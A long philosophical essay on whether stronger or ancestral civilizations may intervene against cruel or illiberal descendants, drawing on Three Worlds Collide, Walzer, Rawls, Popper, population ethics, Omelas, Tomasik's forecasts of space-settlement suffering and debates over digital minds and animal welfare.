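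The Superhappies propose a compromise that would alter all three species. Humans would no longer suffer, and would want to eat babies that had never been conscious. The Superhappies would adopt some human values, including art and humour. The Babyeaters would eat their children before they became sentient, although the children would still flee and object. When the Babyeaters refuse, the Superhappies destroy the Babyeaters' ship and prepare to change their species anyway.

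Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity accepts the bargain. In the other, the Ship's Confessor, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity, stuns Akon to stop him from keeping his promise to the Superhappies. The crew then blow up the star of a human colony to cut the route to Earth. The colony has 15 billion inhabitants and less than four hours to evacuate. The Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters, so they can presumably save the children. Humanity therefore sacrifices a colony to escape an intervention similar to the one it wanted against the Babyeaters.

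### The symmetry problem

Suppose the crew's rule is that a civilization may intervene when another makes children suffer without their consent. If this rule allows humans to save the Babyeater children, it also seems to allow the Superhappies to change humans. A rule that forbids both interventions would leave the Babyeaters free to go on eating children.

A fan commentary, All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, points out that the Superhappies not only seek pleasure but also have friends, create new things and make discoveries about the world outside them. They may be no worse than humans at recognizing a good life.

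The repaired argument offers a better reply. A human child who breaks an arm climbing a tree will usually go on to live a life she is glad to have, and her parents let her climb partly for her own sake. A Babyeater child gains nothing from being eaten. The Superhappies could answer that human parents are mistaken about what is good for their children, and sometimes the Superhappies would be right. Nobody benefits from childhood leukaemia, for example, and parents who refused a safe cure would have little claim to be left alone. But much of the dispute about lesser pains is about how to be a good guardian, and outsiders have less reason to overrule a guardian who makes mistakes than to step in when a child has no guardian.

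The Superhappies also want to alter every adult, which goes far beyond protecting children. Someone can therefore support rescuing the Babyeater children and reject most of the Superhappies' plan without claiming special privilege for humans.

Mill would have more trouble with the Superhappies. He exempted what he called "backward states of society" from the harm principle, and thought despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. The Superhappies see humans as barbarians in this sense. Anyone who accepts Mill's exception has no principled objection to being ruled by a civilization as far ahead of us as he thought Victorian Britain was ahead of its colonies.

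Carlsmith thinks we should try to be the kind of agents that aliens would not dread if they learned they were about to create us. Aliens who had done no serious harm would have good reason to dread a species that improved everyone it met, but much less reason to dread one that intervened only to protect victims.

### Would the rule allow intervention against us?

Factory farming is much harder to defend than the ordinary pains of childhood. The animals did not agree to it, and nobody chose it for their sake. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens. That is roughly ten for every human being, and the Babyeaters also kill about ten times their adult population every year. Breeding has made many meat chickens grow so fast that they have trouble walking, and some farmers keep sows in crates too narrow to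 turn around in.

If these animals are moral patients, the argument from unrepresented victims applies equally to us. A stronger civilization that closed the farms would not violate our right to self-determination, because that right never covered the farms. Many people will find this conclusion hard to accept. People who benefit from a cruel practice usually resent outside interference, as the Babyeaters would have, so their resentment is weak evidence that the interference would be wrong.

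The rule would still protect us by barring the stronger civilization from taking over our governments or altering our minds to make us love chickens. The stronger civilization would also have to consider the people who depend on the farms for food and income. If we were already closing the farms quickly, it might do better to wait.

Carlsmith recounts how Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens who practised something like factory farming. Fridman would want their society to be very different, but Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman was too nice to slaughter the aliens while escaping, and Fridman eventually agreed. Humans could ask a stronger civilization for the same restraint. A farmer has no right to keep animals in misery, but he does not lose his right to live by doing so.

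### Walzer and Luban on intervention

Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about wars between states. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that foreigners should not normally invade a country to reform it, even if its people are not free. He thought that people who live together over generations develop a common life and have a right to work out their own politics within it, which he called the integrity of a community. Following Mill, he understood self-determination as a people's chance to win freedom by its own efforts, with no guarantee of success.

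Walzer defended this view in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) with an invented example. Revolutionaries in Algeria promise a secular democracy but set up a repressive religious dictatorship that subordinates women. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if added to Algeria's water, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats who felt no loss. Walzer thought the Swedes should not use it, because Algerians are entitled to a political life of their own. Using the chemical would closely resemble what the Superhappies want to do to humanity.

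He allowed three exceptions to non-intervention. Foreigners may help a distinct people already fighting for independence, and they may counter another foreign power's intervention in a civil war. They may also intervene where a government is massacring or enslaving people, because talk of self-determination is then "cynical and irrelevant". One of his examples of this third exception was India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971, which stopped the Pakistani army's massacres of Bengalis.

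Walzer's exception for massacre and enslavement follows from his reason for non-intervention. People cannot win freedom by their own efforts while an army is exterminating them, and their extermination is not part of a common life they share with their killers. Walzer was writing about human beings, but his reason seems to apply at least as strongly to animals, which cannot organize a revolt.

David Luban, a philosopher of law, criticized Walzer in two 1980 articles, *Just War and Human Rights* and *The Romance of the Nation-State*. He mainly objected that Walzer moved too easily from the rights of a people to the rights of the state that ruled it. A people's shared life may deserve respect, but a government that rules by terror does not inherit that respect. Walzer had argued that foreigners should usually presume a "fit" between a community and its government. Luban replied that a boot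 also fits the face it stamps on. The absence of a rebellion may only show that the secret police are effective. Luban would permit a proportionate war to defend basic human rights, chiefly the rights to security and subsistence.

If the victims in the cruelty case were human slaves, both men would probably deny that self-determination protected the slaveholders. They might disagree about smaller numbers. The million victims are only 1 in 10,000 of the population, the same proportion as 800 torture victims in a country of 8 million. Walzer would probably regard that country as an ordinary dictatorship that its own citizens must overthrow. He could still call a million victims an atrocity, whatever the size of the population, but he would then need to explain why 800 are too few to count as one.

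Luban's view handles this better than Walzer's. Torturing a prisoner is not a community's own affair just because its government tortures few people. The number of victims matters mainly to whether a war would do more good than harm. Walzer's high threshold for intervention makes more sense as a precaution against foreign armies misjudging countries they do not understand than as an account of what a cruel government is entitled to do.

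### When descendants deny that there are victims

So far, everyone has agreed that the victims can suffer and that their suffering matters. Suppose instead that the 10 billion citizens sincerely deny that the million are moral patients. The harm principle can't settle the dispute, because it forbids harm to others without specifying which beings count as others.

The citizens might be claiming, as a matter of fact, that the million feel nothing. Well-educated people have been wrong about such claims before. As late as the 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain as older children do. These doctors were less blameworthy because they were sincere, but the operations hurt just as much. Evidence from other doctors eventually changed the practice.

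Outsiders can get the facts wrong too. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky, who invented the Babyeaters, is sceptical that pigs are conscious. Carlsmith imagines aliens who conclude that humans are not "schmonscious" because our introspection lacks a mechanism that theirs has. He isn't confident that our own concept of consciousness deserves the moral weight some people put on it, so he would rather err towards including sophisticated agents in our moral concern.

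This is a sensible policy for deciding how to treat beings in one's power, but it is more dangerous as a reason to coerce others. A civilization that thought plants might suffer could use the same policy to stop us from growing wheat. The amount of evidence outsiders need should therefore depend on what they plan to do. A reasonable suspicion might justify asking to examine the million but would not justify a war.

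The citizens might instead accept that the million suffer but deny that this suffering matters. Liberal societies face a similar problem at home in their treatment of animals. The American philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought cruelty to animals was wrong, but he left animals outside his theory because they cannot have a sense of justice. The British political theorist Robert Garner objects to this exclusion in *A Theory of Justice for Animals* (2013). If duties to animals are not duties of justice, a liberal state may have to leave them to each citizen's own view of how to live. Buying factory-farmed meat then looks like a personal choice, and a ban looks like vegetarians imposing their morals on everyone else. Garner therefore includes animals among those to whom we owe justice.

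Alasdair Cochrane, another British political theorist, bases animals' rights on their interests. In *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012), he argues that sentient animals have rights not to be made to suffer or be killed by humans, but no general right not to be used. He does not exempt cultural practices that violate these rights. In *Sentientist Politics* (2018), he proposes that legislatures include representatives for animals. They would be something like the guardians whom the victims in the cruelty case lack.

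A meat-eater who denies that we owe justice to chickens can fairly complain that Garner and Cochrane are asking the state to enforce a view he rejects. But the state would also take a side if it left the matter to each farmer's conscience, because it would allow farmers to treat chickens as things. Leaving slavery to each planter's conscience likewise favored the planters over the slaves. Most liberal states already punish some cruelty to animals, even when the culprit thinks animals don't matter.

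A meat-eater who loses this argument can still campaign to repeal the law. Descendants have no comparable way to challenge restrictions imposed by an ancestor or a stronger outsider, so overruling them should require better evidence. But their sincere belief that their victims do not count should not be enough to prevent interference. If it were, people who profit from cruelty could protect themselves by adopting that belief.

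The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman face a similar difficulty in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022). They tentatively propose that a computer running the right kind of computation can be conscious, and they favour principles of non-discrimination that would stop digital minds from becoming an "abused subordinate caste". But they accept that a society may have to restrict these principles to keep its arrangements politically feasible and broadly acceptable. That compromise may be reasonable where most people already accept that digital minds matter, but in a civilization where 10 billion people deny it, the protections most people would accept might not protect digital minds at all.

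### Victims built to consent

Treatment that would otherwise be cruel can be a person's own business if they consent to it. If the million were ascetics who understood the pain, sought it and could stop whenever they liked, the harm principle would protect their way of life. But a civilization with enough control over minds could design beings to want whatever it planned to do to them.

Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980) includes a cow-like animal bred to want to be eaten. It comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body. When the Englishman Arthur Dent is horrified, one of his companions answers that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

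The philosopher Steve Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* (2011) defends the milder practice of creating artificial people who enjoy menial work. A person designed with other desires would have been somebody else, so the alternative for this person was never to exist. If his life is worth living, it is hard to say how creating him harmed him. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen similarly joked that the pig has a greater interest than anyone in the demand for bacon.

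This may excuse creating someone, but not everything that happens to him afterwards. A father who beats his son can't defend himself by saying that the boy would not otherwise exist. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that people who create an AI with moral status would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children. Petersen's servants might have no complaint if they enjoyed the work and their creators treated them well, but the million are in severe pain, and their pain would still be severe if somebody had made them want it.

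Their agreement would also be poor evidence that the pain was good for them. When a volunteer accepts pain that she could have refused, we learn something about what the pain is worth to her. If a designer has made a being unable to refuse, its agreement mostly reflects what the designer wanted. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, or when an unusually compliant mind can copy itself in huge numbers to meet demand, and here one such mind could supply all million victims.

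The altered Babyeater children present the opposite problem, because they would run away and object but would not suffer. Outsiders who judged only by behaviour would rescue these children and leave the designed million in pain. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* recommends designing AIs so that people's reactions to them match the AIs' real moral status, and avoiding AIs whose status is unclear. The Superhappies' solution for the Babyeaters badly violates the first recommendation.

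The line between ordinary and engineered consent is not sharp. A woman whose parents taught her to value a painful religious discipline did not choose her upbringing, but most liberals would leave her alone if she had heard other views and could stop. Someone might apply the same two tests to a designed being. According to *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, concepts like consent and exploitation may not carry over easily, because people developed them in a world of humans and other animals. A mind built to love severe pain might understand everything, be free to stop and still never want to. Anyone who thinks its makers have wronged it must appeal to how bad the pain is, since the being itself does not object.

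## Can good lives outweigh the suffering a civilization causes?

The citizens in the cruelty case have no right to hurt their victims, but their civilization might still be good on balance because 10 billion of its members are content. Invented numbers help show what people disagree about. On a scale where zero is a life neither better nor worse than never existing, suppose each citizen's life is worth +50 and each victim's −1,000. One victim's life is then as bad as twenty citizens' lives are good.

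The citizens then add 500 billion units and the one million victims subtract 1 billion, for a total of +499 billion. With 100 million victims, the total would still be +400 billion. It would reach zero only at 500 million victims, or one for every twenty citizens. These results depend heavily on the value assigned to each victim's life, and nobody knows how to measure agony on such a scale. If that value were −500,000, one million victims would be enough to bring the total to zero.

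### Amount, share or mere presence

Suppose the civilization founds colonies until there are a thousand copies of it, with 10 trillion citizens and 1 billion victims in total. There is a thousand times as much suffering, but victims make up the same share of the population. Someone who judges by total welfare will think the enlarged civilization a thousand times better. Someone who judges by average quality of life, the other measure the philosopher Philip Kitcher discusses in *Parfit's Puzzle*, will see no change, since the average is about +49.9 either way. Someone who thinks a single tortured life spoils a civilization will condemn both versions.

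The absolute amount of suffering can become decisive if good lives can add only a limited amount of value. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Derek Parfit (2016) describes views on which extra good lives add less and less value, up to some maximum, and he thinks these views face strong objections. Suppose good lives count in full until they have added 600 billion units and then count for nothing, while bad lives always count in full. One civilization is then worth +499 billion, but the thousand copies together are worth −400 billion. This negative total is hard to believe when each copy is splendid by itself and the other copies make nobody in it worse off. More suffering is a stronger reason to act, but the amount alone seems a poor test of whether a civilization is good.

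### Four ways to count the victims

A total utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare and prefers the outcome with the highest sum. On a rights view, each victim has a claim against being tortured that other people's happiness cannot cancel. On a threshold view, torture wrongs the victim, but a large enough benefit can justify it. We assume here that the benefit must be at least 100 times the harm. Some people give preventing severe suffering priority over any amount of happiness, and they might count a life with a welfare of −1,000 as severe suffering.

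Total utilitarians and people who give severe suffering priority rank outcomes, whereas the rights and threshold views concern what the citizens may do. The threshold column below also assumes that the citizens' happiness depends entirely on the cruelty, which is not part of the original case. If they would be just as happy without the cruelty, there is no benefit to justify it.

| Victims | Total welfare | Total utilitarianism | Rights view | Threshold view | Priority for severe suffering |
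|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just under +500 billion | Better than an empty world | Forbidden | Permitted | Worse than an empty world |
| 1 million | +499 billion | Better than an empty world | Forbidden | Permitted | Worse than an empty world |
| 10 million | +490 billion | Better than an empty world | Forbidden | Forbidden | Worse than an empty world |
| 500 million | 0 | Equal to an empty world | Forbidden | Forbidden | Worse than an empty world |
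| 1 billion | −500 billion | Worse than an empty world | Forbidden | Forbidden | Worse than an empty world |

The main objection to total utilitarianism is that it can favour torturing one person to give many others tiny pleasures. Creating one more victim would raise the total if it gave each of the 10 billion citizens slightly more than a ten-millionth of a unit, perhaps the pleasure of a marginally better biscuit. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* argues that allowing torture to create tiny pleasures is even more repugnant than allowing it to prevent tiny pains. Total utilitarians can reply that nobody can picture 10 billion people, so we can't trust our feeling that their small pleasures add up to very little. Magnus Vinding's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* (2022) answers a similar charge about mild discomforts by contrasting neglect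 of numbers with neglect of intensity. Most of us cannot picture extreme agony either, so we may misjudge both sides of the comparison.

A rights view has trouble with suffering that nobody inflicts. Suppose the citizens could prevent a plague from causing two people terrible pain, but only by torturing a third person just as badly. On an absolute rights view, they must refuse. The two might ask why their pain counts for less because a plague causes it. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises this kind of objection to the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, on the grounds that the distinction does not seem important to the victims in the right way. The best reply is that the third person's body is not a resource for solving other people's problems, however serious they are. The plague victims have a strong claim to help, but not to help that requires torturing someone. The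 citizens in the cruelty case cannot use the plague case to justify what they do, since they aren't preventing any greater harm.

A threshold view avoids both extremes but has to draw a line. With our numbers, the citizens may torture 5 million victims but not 5,000,001, and it is hard to see why one more victim should make the difference. Defenders can reply that the exact line is vague but that people can still place it roughly using common moral judgments, much as they can tell a child from an adult without naming the day childhood ends. That reply seems fair. It is more troubling that the permitted number of victims grows with the number of people who benefit, so a civilization could make more torture permissible by having more children.

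### Can happiness make up for a tortured life?

Giving severe suffering absolute priority may look like the most extreme of the four positions, but the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives it from premises that many people would accept:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
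2. However many good lives we add to a world, the addition makes the world worse if enough lives that fall just short of being worth living come with them.
3. We can rank any two populations, the rankings are consistent (if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C), and people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to the ranking.

Therefore there is some depth of suffering at which adding even one life makes the world worse, however many good lives come with it.

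The argument gets from ten billion tortured lives to one by contradiction. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 lives that fall just short of being worth living. By the third premise, two tortured lives would then be no worse than 2,000 such lives, and ten billion would be no worse than 10 trillion, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning applies to any number in place of 1,000, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of these slightly bad lives. Since enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any amount of happiness, one tortured life can too.

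Mogensen calls the conclusion lexical threshold negative utilitarianism and does not claim that we should accept it. He thinks its most serious problem is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, because somebody in the future will almost certainly have a life that bad. He offers two replies. The threshold could be so low that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. And a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine what people should do, so they might still have strong reasons to keep humanity going.

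The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* adds that the conclusion compares terrible lives only with happy ones. Someone could accept it and still believe that killing is so bad that wiping out humanity would be worse than letting it continue. That objection would not apply if humanity died out because everyone freely chose not to have children. This reply can provide a reason not to kill people to prevent suffering, but the conclusion still implies that an empty universe is better than one with trillions of wonderful lives and a single wretched one.

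To avoid this, we could give up the first premise and accept that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Or we could give up the second premise. Mogensen describes a theory on which each life has two scores, one for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. In its simplest form, the theory ranks populations by their deep scores and uses the trivial scores only to break ties. Enough meaningful lives could then compensate for any number of slightly bad ones. But severe agony presumably lowers the deep score, so in the cruelty case we'd still have to weigh the victims' deep losses against the citizens' deep gains.

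### Omelas

In Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), a joyful city depends on the misery of one child, who sits starving and covered in sores in a locked room. If anyone rescued the child, the city's happiness would end. All the citizens learn about this. Most come to accept it, but a few leave and never return.

In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Brian Tomasik argues that people who think Omelas should not exist should also reconsider their support for spreading into space. Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, gives happiness very little moral weight compared with extreme pain. When he read the story in 2006, though, he thought that objecting to Omelas meant paying too little attention to the city's joy. He now thinks the comparison makes space settlement look better than it should, because he expects a real spacefaring civilization to contain far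 more suffering per unit of happiness than Omelas does.

One objection is that the misery of the child in Omelas is certain, while settlers might eliminate suffering. Tomasik replies that the people of Omelas do not want the child to suffer either, but they cannot have their paradise without it. He thinks settlers cannot have theirs without a serious risk of vast suffering. The comparison is fair if that risk is unavoidable, but settlers who could reduce it and do not are worse than the people of Omelas. The citizens in the cruelty case are also worse if they would be just as happy without their victims.

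Our reaction to the Omelas story is weak evidence that happiness cannot outweigh misery. Mogensen thinks we sympathize with the people who leave because we judge that the city wrongs the child and that they are right not to be complicit. Their leaving doesn't help the child, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to make the world better. He also imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that Omelas does not benefit from her suffering, but that rescuing her would destroy the city. In this version, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that this version adds the badness of destroying a city, and that the child's suffering, although horrific, is mild compared with the worst possible suffering. Both points are reasonable, but neither undermines Mogensen's explanation of the original story.

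### Tomasik's forecast

The strength of the argument from Omelas depends on the prediction behind it. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last updated in 2019), Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate covers total suffering but not happiness, so someone could accept it and still expect the future to be good on balance.

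He gives several reasons. Settlers might spread wild animals, most of which die painfully soon after birth. They might run huge numbers of simulations containing minds that can suffer, whether for science, entertainment or military planning. Some useful computer processes might resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer themselves, and their owners might care more about profit than about that suffering. There may also be sources of suffering that nobody has thought of. Settlers could in principle rescue suffering creatures on other planets, but nobody has found any such creatures, and environmentalists might want to leave them alone.

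Tomasik also points out that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that captured much more could run far more minds, so suffering would probably increase unless it was extremely rare among them. This seems to be his best argument, because it does not assume that anyone is cruel. But we can conclude much less from it about the share of minds that suffer, which could fall sharply even as the number suffering rose.

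Human settlement of space could reduce suffering if aliens would otherwise settle the same regions and behave worse. In Tomasik's example, compassionate humans would cause half as much suffering as aliens, but there is an even chance that humans lose control to forces as bad as the aliens. Human settlement would then cause, on average, three quarters as much suffering as alien settlement. It would reduce suffering only if the chance of aliens arriving in our place was above 75%, and he thinks it is hard to be that confident.

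Parfit also gives some reason for optimism. In an essay left unfinished at his death in 2017, he wrote that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. Tomasik doubts that people will use such abilities well, citing intelligent people who know how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway. For the same reason, he is unconvinced by the argument that humanity should expand because it can always stop later if expansion proves to be a mistake. Parfit's claim concerns only human suffering and the ability to prevent it, so it is compatible with most of Tomasik's fears. The 70% figure is still a personal guess, and nobody has a good way to check it.

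Despite his forecast, Tomasik advises people who want to reduce suffering not to fight space settlement, because somebody will probably go ahead anyway and people who refuse to take part will lose influence. He would rather offer a bargain in which his side lets the settlers expand and the settlers agree to safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife or creating simulations that suffer. The two sides could also stop funding campaigns against each other and spend the money on something they both support. If he is wrong and settlement reduces suffering, the bargain will not have prevented settlement. Delaying or restricting settlement would require more power over other people than the bargain would. However, descendants who never agreed to the bargain may not keep it.

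### The criticism of easygoing liberalism

A civilization can also lose much of its potential value without torturing anyone. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) criticize "easygoing liberalism", the view that material abundance and individual freedom are basically enough for a mostly great future. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature is thriving, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

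They set a high bar for "mostly great". On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve is 1, a mostly great future must score at least 0.5. If the common-sense utopia scores less than that, a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than a guaranteed utopia. A future can fall below 0.5 and still be wonderful. Moorhouse warned in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a world with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow.

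Moorhouse and MacAskill think a civilization could lose most of its potential value through one moral error. Suppose people own digital minds that enjoy their lives but are much worse off than they could have been. If these minds vastly outnumber humans, an error about how to treat them affects nearly everyone. Or suppose a civilization fills itself with blissful beings that have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. If those things matter for their own sake, it has wasted most of its resources, but if only pleasure matters, the mistake would be to give up bliss for them. In either case, the inhabitants might be content and never notice the error. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that liberals in particular might mistakenly permit some suffering out of respect for autonomy.

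They suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. For example, a future might score 0.9 out of 1 on five factors but 0.1 on the sixth, its treatment of digital minds. The average score would be 0.77, but the product would be only about 0.06. Similarly, severe depression can ruin a life in which everything else is going well. This model explains how a single failure could spoil a future, but it assumes that the factors multiply. It also represents cruelty poorly, because a product of scores between 0 and 1 is never negative, and a world of torture could be worse than nothing.

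An easygoing liberal could reply that there is a limit to how good a future can be and that the common-sense utopia comes close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this depends on how the limit works. Two ways it could work both have unattractive results. If the limit applies to good and bad things separately, one solar system's worth of misery could keep a civilization that fills the reachable universe from being mostly great. If it applies to what remains after subtracting the bad from the good, a future with a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies good enough to cancel it out, and one happy solar system would count as mostly great.

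In *Liberalism Forever*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) think choosing good institutions is more useful than imagining the best outcome. They defend markets and democracy as likely to produce the most value, even if that never reaches half of what is possible. They compare an illiberal takeover with a 20% chance of achieving 50% of the possible value to a liberal society certain to achieve 45%. They prefer the liberal society because the takeover would achieve only 10% of the possible value on average.

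This is a good reason not to seize power in pursuit of a perfect world, if the probabilities are anything like that. It is less reassuring for the million victims, who may have neither the money to influence markets nor the votes to influence democracies. Goldstein and Salib would give legal rights to AIs with their own goals, partly to give them an incentive to behave well. A chicken cannot respond to such an incentive, so we would need some other reason to protect it.

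### A good total does not excuse cruelty

If the civilization in the cruelty case is worth +499 billion, it does not follow, even on total utilitarianism, that anyone must tolerate the cruelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that consequentialists think an action is right only if it produces the most good. Freeing the victims and giving them lives as good as the citizens' would raise the total to about +500.05 billion. If the citizens can do that with little loss of welfare, a total utilitarian must condemn them for keeping the million in pain.

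The calculation also limits how much harm a rescue may do. Raising a million lives from −1,000 to +50 gains 1.05 billion units. A total utilitarian would therefore support a rescue that reduced the welfare of each of the 10 billion citizens by a tenth of a unit, but not one that halved their welfare. Someone with a rights view could also reject the second rescue if it meant attacking citizens who had no part in the cruelty. Both objections are to the harm the rescuers would do, and they no longer apply if the rescuers find a gentler method.

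People who think about whole futures often compare a civilization with extinction, so they can easily miss the citizens' other options. A future with the victims may be far better than no future, but the citizens could also have the same civilization without the torture. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, draws a related distinction by defining a moral catastrophe mainly as a loss of value, whether or not anyone has done wrong.

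A bad total doesn't determine what outsiders may do either. With 600 million victims, the civilization would be worth −100 billion, and a total utilitarian would think an empty world better. But if outsiders could free the victims without killing anybody, destroying the civilization would end 10 billion good lives and deprive the 600 million victims of the good lives they could have had.

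## Should illiberal descendants be tolerated if dissenters can leave?

A civilization can be illiberal without keeping anyone in pain. Suppose we change the closure case so that the 95% still vote to ban elections and dissent, but let anyone who dislikes the new order leave. They don't torture or attack anyone. People who stay when they could go have arguably accepted the arrangement, so it is harder to say the majority is choosing for them. Whether outsiders should tolerate this civilization depends mainly on whether it endangers other people's freedom and whether its members really can leave.

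### Popper's paradox of tolerance

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that "unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance". He reasoned that if a tolerant society will not defend itself against intolerant people, they will destroy both the society and its tolerance. The remark appears in a chapter note, and Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* points out that Popper barely returned to the subject.

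Popper thought suppressing intolerant ideas would be very unwise as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though people sometimes cite his note as a licence to silence bigots. He wanted to keep force available against people who refuse to argue. In a passage quoted in *On the Paradox of Tolerance*, he warned that such people may forbid their followers to listen to reason and teach them to answer it with "their fists or pistols".

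Popper's claim that unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance is too strong, since a tolerant society could put up with a few weak fanatics indefinitely. He was predicting what happens when the fanatics are strong and nobody resists them. He also described a paradox of democracy, in which a majority chooses to be ruled by a tyrant (*Popper's Paradox of Democracy*, 2012).

Our illiberal civilization fits part of Popper's description, because its government forbids people to hear opposing arguments. But Popper was defending a tolerant society against people who would destroy it, and this civilization leaves its neighbours alone. It does threaten its own tolerant dissenters, who could claim a right to defend themselves, and outsiders could claim a right to help them. If the dissenters can leave and live tolerantly elsewhere, however, there is much less need for anyone to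 use force.

### Rawls on the intolerant

In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls gave more exact conditions for restraining the intolerant. He first asked whether a religious sect that rejects equal liberty, in a society with a just constitution, could complain if others suppressed it. He thought it could not, because a complaint accuses someone of breaking a principle that both sides accept. A member of the sect might reply that he makes no exception for himself, since he believes that everyone must obey God. Rawls answered that this belief doesn't give any person or institution the authority to decide for others what God requires.

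It does not follow that others may suppress the sect. Rawls noted that citizens can object to an injustice even if its victim has no standing to complain. Citizens may restrict the sect's freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and free institutions are in danger. Even then, they must act to protect equal liberty, not merely to give some people more liberty at others' expense. Outsiders therefore could not justify suppressing an illiberal colony by claiming that doing so would increase total liberty in the universe.

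Rawls expected such danger to be rare. People who benefit from a just constitution tend to become loyal to it, so a small intolerant sect will probably soften over time. But a sect may start too strong or grow too fast for this to happen, and he called that case "a practical dilemma which philosophy alone cannot resolve".

Voegeli (2017), in *Liberalism and Tolerance*, sets out a conservative doubt about this kind of optimism. If civilization takes constant effort to maintain, a liberal society may not perpetuate itself, and it might sometimes need to use power against members who have not yet harmed anyone. Voegeli is discussing Mill, but the doubt applies to Rawls as well. However, almost any government could use this doubt to excuse coercion. Rawls guarded against this by requiring evidence that people with different beliefs could all assess. Rousseau, for example, refused to tolerate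 sects that considered outsiders damned, because he thought people could not live in peace with neighbours whom they believed God would punish. Rawls replied that experience had not supported this.

Rawls designed his danger test for people who share a constitution. A distant civilization with no means of reaching us would pass it, since it threatens only its own members' liberty. But Rawls's main reason for expecting an intolerant sect to become more tolerant is that its members benefit from free institutions and grow loyal to them. Distant colonists who have never lived under such institutions have no similar reason to become loyal to them.

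Outsiders will be tempted to act against an illiberal civilization while it is still weak, because it will be harder to restrain once it is strong. But at that stage it may have done nothing to them, and repression at home is poor evidence that it plans conquest. Enver Hoxha's communist government in Albania crushed dissent for four decades without invading its neighbours. Rapid growth is a reason to watch a civilization closely, but before acting, outsiders also need some sign that it intends to use its strength against them.

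Nobody has experience of a civilization that does not exist yet, so a prediction that illiberal descendants will become conquerors may be no better founded than Rousseau's prediction about the sects. Yet if people wait for good evidence, they may get it only when the civilization is too strong to resist. They can reasonably prepare defences and maintain free societies elsewhere based on a guess, because neither step restricts anybody. Forbidding settlers to found a colony because their great-grandchildren might become aggressive would require much stronger evidence.

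### Decent peoples and their dissenters

Rawls was more tolerant of whole societies than many liberals expected. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined a Muslim country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims may hold the highest offices but people of other religions can practise their faith without fear. He called such a society "decent" if it does not attack others, protects basic human rights, and has officials who sincerely believe its laws serve the good of all its members.

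Kazanistan is not a democracy, but it consults its people through the groups they belong to. Officials must give a serious answer to dissenters, who may protest again if it does not satisfy them. Rawls also required such a society to let people emigrate, and to help them do so, because its religious freedom may be unequal.

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls argues that toleration requires liberal peoples to treat decent peoples as equals and not use military, economic or diplomatic pressure to change them. He even opposed government subsidies that would reward decent peoples for becoming more liberal, although he thought private citizens could raise money for this purpose. He thought contempt would cause bitterness, while a decent people treated with respect might reform itself.

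The illiberal civilization lets dissenters leave, but it is still not decent by Rawls's standard, because it bans the dissent that he required officials to answer. If it protects most other human rights, it resembles what he called a benevolent absolutism, a society that gives its members no meaningful part in political decisions. He did not include benevolent absolutisms among the peoples whom liberals should treat as equals, but he thought they had a right to defend themselves against attack, so on his view their lack of elections does not justify invading them.

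Critics often object that Rawls abandons dissenters even in decent societies. A Christian in Kazanistan who would make an excellent chief justice is barred from the job, though she has done nothing to deserve it. Rawls replied that we can treat groups as equals even when their members are unequal within them. A government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches on the same terms, though only the Catholic Church is hierarchical. But a woman who leaves the Catholic Church keeps her house, her job and her vote, because the state protects them. The Christian in Kazanistan has to leave her country to escape its hierarchy.

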